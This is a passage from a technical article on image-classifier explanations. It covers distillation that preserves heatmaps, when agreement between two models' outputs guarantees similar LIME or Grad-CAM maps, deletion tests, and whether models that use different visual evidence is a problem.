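Here $E_T$ and $E_S$ are the teacher's and student's heatmaps for the class that the teacher predicts, $\cos$ is their cosine similarity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The table gives results for four student designs on birds in the wrong habitat, with Grad-CAM heatmaps in the new term. Label agreement is between the student and the teacher.

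| Student | Accuracy, outputs only | Accuracy, maps added | Label agreement, outputs only | Label agreement, maps added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5% | 32.2% | 55.5% | 64.4% |
| EfficientNet | 27.5% | 37.8% | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| MobileNet | 22.3% | 36.0% | 57.0% | 68.2% |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1% | 37.0% | 57.1% | 68.6% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy in a two-class task, so even the improved students still relied heavily on the background. The teacher was often wrong too. ConvNeXt agreed with it on 55.5% of the pictures but was right on only 20.5%, so both were wrong on at least 35%. Still, the gains are good evidence that the extra term changed what the students used. If a network had learned to imitate the heatmap without changing its evidence, its labels on birds in the wrong habitat would probably not have improved. Longer training and blending pairs of pictures also raised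 agreement, as one would expect if more varied pictures help to separate the cues.

A second experiment shows that a model's outputs can carry little information about its evidence. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used two teachers that classified photographs of everyday objects with almost equal accuracy. One put 75.7% of its positive attribution inside the boxes around the objects, and the other put 65.0% there. Students trained only on the teachers' outputs put 60.1% and 58.9% there, so most of the difference between the teachers was lost. Students trained with the explanation term put 71.1% and 60.3% there, which preserved the difference.

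The extra term had little effect on the outputs when training images were plentiful and varied. A ResNet-18 distilled from a ResNet-34 on all of ImageNet reached 71.8% accuracy with or without the term, and agreement with the teacher's labels rose only from 81.2% to 81.6%. With 50 images per class, the term raised agreement from 55.5% to 61.7%. Even on the full dataset, a student trained by ordinary distillation gave a different label from its teacher for nearly one image in five, so distilled students often don't keep their teachers' outputs.

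Preserving heatmaps during compression is an older idea. In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) distilled a VGG16 teacher into students with a half, a quarter and an eighth as many channels per layer. They then repeated the distillation with a loss term that matched each student's Grad-CAM maps to the teacher's. The table compares each student's maps with the teacher's, using only pictures that the student classified correctly. Average precision measures how well a network ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't, and the teacher scored 91.8%.

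| Student's channels | Average precision, outputs only | Average precision, maps added | Map similarity, outputs only | Map similarity, maps added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 83.8% | 86.6% | 0.705 | 0.873 |
| A quarter | 81.3% | 83.7% | 0.650 | 0.841 |
| An eighth | 76.9% | 80.1% | 0.563 | 0.813 |

The similarity scores are cosine similarities, which, unlike Pearson correlations, are above zero even for unrelated heatmaps if the maps have no negative values. For two unrelated maps with the same mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the score is about $m^2/(m^2+s^2)$. This is 0.5 when the standard deviation equals the mean, which can easily happen in a map with a few bright regions. The smallest student's 0.563 may therefore be little better than chance. All the students were also much less accurate than the teacher, so their probabilities probably differed a good deal from the teacher's.

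Park and colleagues found that a related version of the matching term also brought other kinds of map closer to the teacher's quality. In LRP maps, the brightest pixel lay on the object in 65% of cases for the teacher, 53% for the smallest student and 64% for the same student with the term added. The training had matched only Grad-CAM maps, so the improvement probably wasn't confined to that method. Pruning had a milder effect than distillation. After repeated rounds of pruning and retraining removed 97% of VGG16's weights, the similarity was 0.790, and matching the maps raised it to 0.920.

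In more recent studies, too, accurate students can have worse maps. Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained small MobileNets to distinguish 50 ImageNet classes, with a ResNet-50 as the teacher. The students that learned only from the teacher's probabilities were the most accurate, at 84.4%. Those that learned only from the true labels had the most faithful maps, which also matched the objects' outlines best. The study scored the quality of each network's maps but did not compare maps between networks, so its results don't show how much of the teacher's evidence the students kept.

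Training a student network to copy a teacher's outputs can also make the two more alike internally. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite work in which distilled students had Grad-CAM maps closer to the teacher's than independently trained networks did. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found that distillation also made a student's features more like the teacher's, especially when training pictures were scarce. Their measure compares which pairs of pictures each network treats as similar, and two networks can agree on that while using different parts of each picture.

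Another way to preserve evidence is to match the features inside the networks. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, did this for students that need only a few of the teacher's classes. At each chosen layer they added the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert V(a_S - \mu_S) - U^\top (a_T - \mu_T) \big\rVert^2$$

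where $a_S$ and $a_T$ are the student's and teacher's features and $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are their averages. The matrix $U$ selects the directions in the teacher's features that contribute most to the margin between its two most probable classes, so the student doesn't have to copy the rest. The matrix $V$ can only rotate or reflect the student's features, which prevents it from making up for features the student never learned. The students' pixel heatmaps came closer to the teacher's than with existing methods, although the loss contained no heatmaps.

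## When can output agreement stand in for explanation agreement?

When classifiers A and B both give the roadside bicycle a probability of 0.9, they agree on one picture. If they also agreed with the wheel, the kerb or any other combination of regions hidden, they would have to be responding to those regions in much the same way. LIME computes its map from the outputs on such altered copies, so close agreement on the copies guarantees similar LIME maps. Grad-CAM maps can still differ, however closely the outputs agree, because they are computed from the network's internal layers.

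### How outputs on masked pictures determine a LIME map

LIME fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs on about 1,000 masked copies of a picture. Let each row of a matrix $X$ record which superpixels are visible in one copy, with an extra column of ones for the constant. Let $\Pi$ be the diagonal matrix of the copies' weights and $y$ the list of outputs. The solution of the weighted ridge regression is

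$$\beta = (X^\top \Pi X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top \Pi\, y = H y$$

The matrix $H$ depends on the masks, the weights and $\lambda$, but not on the classifier. The coefficients are therefore a linear function of the outputs. If A and B get the same masks and weights, and their outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every copy, then

$$|\beta^A_j - \beta^B_j| = \Big|\sum_i H_{ji}\,(y^A_i - y^B_i)\Big| \le \varepsilon \sum_i |H_{ji}|$$

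The sum on the right is a fixed number that anyone running LIME can compute. Garreau and Mardaoui prove the same linearity for the values that the coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) covers linearity and stability for tabular data.

The fixed number is small in the simplest case, where there are many copies and they all count equally. Each coefficient is then the average output with its superpixel visible minus the average output with it hidden. Each average differs between the models by at most $\varepsilon$, so each coefficient differs by at most $2\varepsilon$.

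A stronger bound covers the whole map. In the same simple case, whether one superpixel is visible is independent of whether another is, which limits how much all the coefficients can differ together:

$$\sqrt{\sum_j (\beta^A_j - \beta^B_j)^2} \le 2\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two models' outputs on the masked copies. With only 1,000 copies and 100 superpixels, the multiple is closer to 3 than to 2.

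### What a low LIME correlation means

The bound also works in reverse. If two maps correlate at $r$, the outputs on the masked copies must have differed by at least

$$\delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, s\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where $s$ is the square root of the sum of squared deviations of A's coefficients from their mean. For the lung scans, where the maps correlated at about 0.25, this gives $\delta \ge 0.48s$ if sampling noise played no part.

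The size of their difference depends on $s$, which can be tiny. Garreau and Mardaoui calculate the coefficients for a detector that outputs 1 if all $p$ superpixels containing a shape are visible, and 0 otherwise. Each of these superpixels gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. The coefficients are the same for a detector that needs only one of the $p$ superpixels to be visible, because hiding one changes the output only when all the others are already hidden.

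In an image with 100 superpixels, if one superpixel determines the output, its coefficient is 1, and a correlation of 0.25 between two models' LIME maps requires their outputs to differ typically by at least 0.48. If any one of eight superpixels is enough to produce the output, each has a coefficient of only 0.008, and the required difference falls to 0.01. Two models with eight redundant superpixels could therefore have poorly correlated LIME maps while giving almost the same probability on nearly every masked copy. Reporting the size of the coefficients alongside the correlation would reveal such cases.

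Sampling noise is the other possible cause, and theory is little help in ruling it out. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of copies grows, but their theorem requires a number of copies proportional to $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $d$ is the number of superpixels and $\nu$ controls the weights. With 100 superpixels and the default $\nu = 0.25$, this factor is above $10^{41}$. In practice LIME converges with far fewer copies, so the noise has to be measured.

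High LIME agreement also doesn't guarantee that two models combine evidence in the same way. Suppose A outputs 1 only when the wheel and the frame are both visible, and B outputs 1 when either is. Both give the intact picture a probability of 1. If LIME weights all masked copies equally, both models also get coefficients of 0.5 for the wheel and the frame, so their LIME maps are identical. Yet A outputs 0 and B outputs 1 on the half of the masked copies that show exactly one part. LIME's linear coefficients can't represent this difference between "and" and "or". *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) also showed that poor choices of settings can make LIME miss important features, so two models' maps could agree because both omit the same one.

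### Explaining the function or its internals

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. It proposes that an explanation method should give such networks identical maps, a requirement it calls implementation invariance. LIME meets this requirement if it uses the same masks for both networks. The gradients of the output with respect to the pixels also meet it, because they depend only on the function from pixels to output.

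CAM and Grad-CAM maps can change even when a network's outputs stay the same. For example, a step that rearranges the final grid just before average pooling scrambles the CAM map without changing any output. A network could also replace every value in a feature map with that map's average just before pooling. If the evidence on a 2 × 2 grid was 2, 0, 0 and 0, every cell would become 0.5 and the map would lose its peak.

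The usual fixes can't restore the peak in this example. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) shows that CAM violates implementation invariance when a constant is added to the map, and notes that rescaling the map from its minimum to its maximum removes the constant. Mapping the margin between two classes removes any pattern that the classes share. Neither fix works here because every position in the final grid contributes equally to the new network's score, even though the score still depends on the photograph's pixels exactly as it did before.

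"Evidence" therefore refers to two things that can differ. LIME estimates which regions of the photograph change the output when removed, while CAM displays where in the final grid the score comes from.

| Method | Both models compute the same function | Outputs are close on all the masked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with shared masks | identical maps | similar coefficients |
| Pixel gradients | identical maps | no guarantee |
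| CAM and Grad-CAM | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Pixel gradients fall in between because a function's slope can change a lot while its value barely changes. For example, adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to an output changes the output by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1.

### Where the proxy works

Output agreement can replace a comparison of LIME maps when it is measured on the masked images, both models get the same masks, and the LIME coefficients aren't close to zero. This saves no computation, since LIME needs those outputs anyway, but it is more direct because the difference in outputs can be reported without fitting a linear model.

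Output agreement on ordinary pictures can also be enough, even for CAM, when two models share a frozen ResNet-50 backbone and differ only in a linear head for two classes. The margin is a weighted sum of 2,048 pooled features plus a constant, which makes 2,049 unknowns. If the two models have equal margins on 2,049 pictures whose features are linearly independent (counting the constant as a feature), their margin weights must be equal, and so must their margin maps for every picture. A linear head on the flattened grid would need 100,353 such pictures. Nearly equal margins constrain the weights less, because the features of real photographs vary mostly in a few directions, and the weights in the other directions can still differ considerably.

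Output agreement can partly stand in for explanation agreement when two separate networks agree on varied pictures that break up the usual combinations, such as bicycles in kitchens and roads without bicycles. This is good evidence that neither network relies on the road alone, but it provides little evidence of which part of the bicycle each one uses.

Output agreement cannot stand in for explanation agreement when it has been measured only on ordinary test images in which the cues occur together. It is an even worse substitute when only the labels or the accuracy match. Most published comparisons are of this kind, including those between networks and their quantised copies.

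### Do mild changes to the picture help?

Altering a picture slightly is easier than hiding its regions one by one. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether the consistency of a single model's predictions under such alterations helps to identify wrong ones, once the softmax confidence is known. They rotated each picture by two degrees, changed its brightness and contrast by 10%, added faint noise, blurred it slightly and compressed it. They then scored each prediction's consistency by how often its label stayed the same and how little its confidence changed.

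On clean pictures, the top probability separated right from wrong predictions better than the consistency score did. For frozen convolutional networks with new linear heads, the top probability had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.819 for the consistency score, which took 8 to 15 times as much computation. The consistency score was also worse on average for transformers and for networks trained from scratch.

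The explanation lies in the logit margin. For a label to flip, the leading logit must fall and a rival must rise by a combined amount at least as large as the margin $\gamma$. If $\Delta$ is the list of changes in the logits, this means that

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

The original output already contains the margin, so the altered copies can add information only if wrong predictions move further than right ones with the same margin. Among pictures with similar margins, the size of the movement barely distinguished wrong predictions from right ones (AUROC 0.515, where 0.5 is chance).

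On images corrupted by noise, where confidence was misleading, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. The most useful alteration was a slight blur, which partly removes the noise. But combining consistency with confidence helped on these images only when the combined detector had trained on labelled examples of similar noise. When it had trained on other corruptions, such as blur and weather effects, the gain was 0.002.

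The score also detected small changes designed to cause errors, with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the top probability. An attacker who knew about the test could push its detection rate below chance, but very few of those attacks changed the label.

Consistent labels can also be wrong. On retinal scans, the convolutional networks were right only 62% to 65% of the time, yet over 91% of their labels stayed the same after the alterations. Kalita and Singh attribute part of this to the rarity of some conditions in the training data.

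They didn't compare the evidence that models use, but their choice of alterations suggests why such tests wouldn't detect a difference in that evidence. A two-degree rotation leaves both the wheel and the kerb in the picture, so classifiers A and B could both pass with perfect scores. To tell them apart, a test has to remove one cue and leave the other.

### Comparing two models in practice

The easiest first step in deciding whether model B can replace model A is to compare their logit margins. These can show a large difference in the strength of the evidence even when both probabilities are close to 1, but they don't show where in the image the evidence is. The flip inequality also applies here, because its proof uses only two lists of logits, which can come from two models as well as from two pictures. If A's margin is 3 and the distance between A's and B's logits is below 2.12, the two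 models must choose the same label.

The next check is to correlate the two models' margins within each class, first among the bicycles and then among the other pictures. This removes the agreement that arises because both models learned the labels. A high correlation within a class shows that the same pictures are easy or hard for both models, though this might be because some photographs are blurred. A low correlation suggests that the models may rely on different evidence, unless the margins in that class barely vary.

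Heatmap comparisons need a noise floor, which is an estimate of how much the maps differ through random variation alone. For LIME, this means repeating the comparison with several sets of masks and using each set for both models. If the models had separate masks, even identical models would appear to differ. If the models come from separate training runs, each design also needs several runs, as in the authenticity study by Re Depaolini and Hasson. They also measured how well LIME's linear model reproduced the network's outputs for each picture, since coefficients from a bad fit explain nothing. A noise floor accounts for random variation but not for errors that recur in every run, such as Grad-CAM marking a region that the network cannot use.

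Two kinds of explainer can catch some of those errors. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) show how misleading a single method can be in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained several networks to classify defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. A ResNet-18 with added attention modules and a DenseNet-121 had the same balanced accuracy, 90.1%, but their Grad-CAM maps usually highlighted different corners of the same wafer. Each network's map looked much the same for every wafer, whatever the defect, so the differences between the maps don't show that the networks used different evidence.

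Jia and colleagues then removed pixels in the order given by each map and averaged the predicted class's probability over the removals, so a lower score is better. They compared Grad-CAM with RISE, which applies thousands of random masks to the picture and averages them, weighting each mask by the class's probability on the masked picture. Like LIME's coefficients, a RISE map is linear in the outputs, so close outputs on the masked pictures guarantee close maps. The second dataset in the table contains photographs of manufactured objects, some defective.

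| Network | Wafers, Grad-CAM | Wafers, RISE | Objects, Grad-CAM | Objects, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with attention | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |

On the wafers, removing pixels in random order scored 0.498 for the ResNet and 0.508 for the DenseNet, so Grad-CAM was about as informative as chance. The disagreement between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps was therefore poor evidence that they relied on different regions. Low resolution may be part of the reason. Standard versions of both networks shrink a 64 × 64 picture to a 2 × 2 grid, so each cell of the map covers a quarter of the wafer. On the photographs of objects, Grad-CAM did better than RISE for all three networks. Neither method is a safe choice in every case, and Jia and colleagues conclude that a score applies to a particular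 combination of model, explainer and method of removal.

The way pixels are removed in a deletion test can change how networks rank. Among four networks tested on the wafers, a small transformer explained by its attention weights scored best when removed pixels were set to zero (0.221) but third when they were blurred (0.693). The ResNet went from third to first. A deletion test should therefore use at least two ways of replacing pixels and include a random removal order for comparison. Restoring regions to an empty or blurred picture is a useful second test because it can reveal a cue that deletion misses when another cue can take its place.

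The most informative step is to swap the masks: hide the region that matters to A and run B, then do the reverse. Cross-testing does something similar by restoring one network's regions and showing them to another. For the two bicycle classifiers, with a starting margin of 2.2 each, the results might look like this:

| Region hidden | Fall in A's margin | Fall in B's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel, A's top region | 1.9 | 0.2 |
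| Kerb, B's top region | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Random region of equal size | 0.1 | 0.1 |

These invented numbers would show that the models depend on different regions, regardless of their heatmaps. If hiding the wheel had lowered both models' scores by 1.9, the heatmaps would have exaggerated the difference. A swap may not reveal that the models react differently to the filling, which the random region checks only roughly, or that they use the same region for different reasons. For example, one might recognise the wheel by its spokes and the other by its black tyre, and only a picture with a white tyre would distinguish them.

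### Is different evidence a problem?

Some researchers use heatmap similarity to decide whether a model is fit for a task. In *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Halimi Milani, Nikho and colleagues (2025) tried to detect when a network trained for one dental X-ray task was mistakenly applied to another. They compared each image's Grad-CAM map with a reference network's average map, using seven measures of similarity, and trained a second classifier on the results. This classifier identified the wrong networks with 87.5% accuracy.

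That is useful for catching gross mistakes, but it leaves one image in eight misjudged, and no single measure separated the wrong networks from the suitable ones. Pearson correlations with the reference ran from −0.79 to 0.81 for the wrong networks and from −0.77 to 0.94 for the suitable ones. The average overlap was 0.46 for the suitable networks and 0.32 for the wrong ones, about the 0.33 expected by chance when each map keeps its top half. A check on the first layer's feature maps was much more accurate, at 99.4%. Halimi Milani and colleagues don't mention keeping each network's images together when they divided the data, so the second classifier may partly have learned to recognise particular networks. The test also treats the reference network's evidence as correct, so a better model that used different evidence could fail it.

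Others want explanations checked separately from accuracy before a model goes into use. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, propose reporting how often a model's heatmap falls on regions that people consider relevant. They trained three copies of a ResNet-50 on the same balanced data to recognise smiles.

| Model | Accuracy | Heatmap peaks on the mouth | Heatmap peaks on the nose |
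|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% |

This supports checking explanation agreement separately, since accuracy did not reveal the difference. But the models' evidence may have differed less sharply than the numbers suggest, because the mouth and nose are probably only about one cell apart on the final 7 × 7 grid, and Bang and colleagues didn't hide either region or compare the models' probabilities.

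Jia and colleagues would go further and require a deployed heatmap to come with its deletion scores, a comparison with a method such as RISE, and a description of how pixels were removed. Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for similar reasons in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Every such map depends on choices that readers rarely see, such as what replaces a hidden region.

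A third position is that using different evidence does no harm if each source is sound. People can recognise a smile from the mouth, the cheeks or the eyes, so a model that ignores the mouth isn't necessarily wrong. Bang and colleagues point out that such a model may be the better choice where people wear masks, and that an ensemble of models using different valid cues could cope better when part of a face is covered. Re Depaolini and Hasson found that combining their models improved predictions of human ratings, even though the models' heatmaps agreed only weakly.

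Agreement between two classifiers' outputs is a better sign that they are right when they use different evidence, which supports the case for ensembles. Suppose two classifiers for a two-class task are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of pictures and both are wrong on 1%, so an answer they agree on is right about 98.8% of the time. If they use the same evidence and always make the same errors, an answer they agree on is right only 90% of the time.

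The argument depends on the errors being independent, and different heatmaps don't guarantee independence. One model may use the kerb and another the tarmac, but a picture of a kitchen has neither. The purpose also matters. Re Depaolini and Hasson wanted to learn which cues people use when they judge a picture's authenticity, and for that, several equally good models with conflicting explanations are a serious problem. For someone who only needs reliable labels, the conflict matters less than whether each cue still goes with its class in the pictures the model will be used on. Heatmaps can suggest which cues might cause errors, but only testing on pictures that separate the cues can show whether they do.
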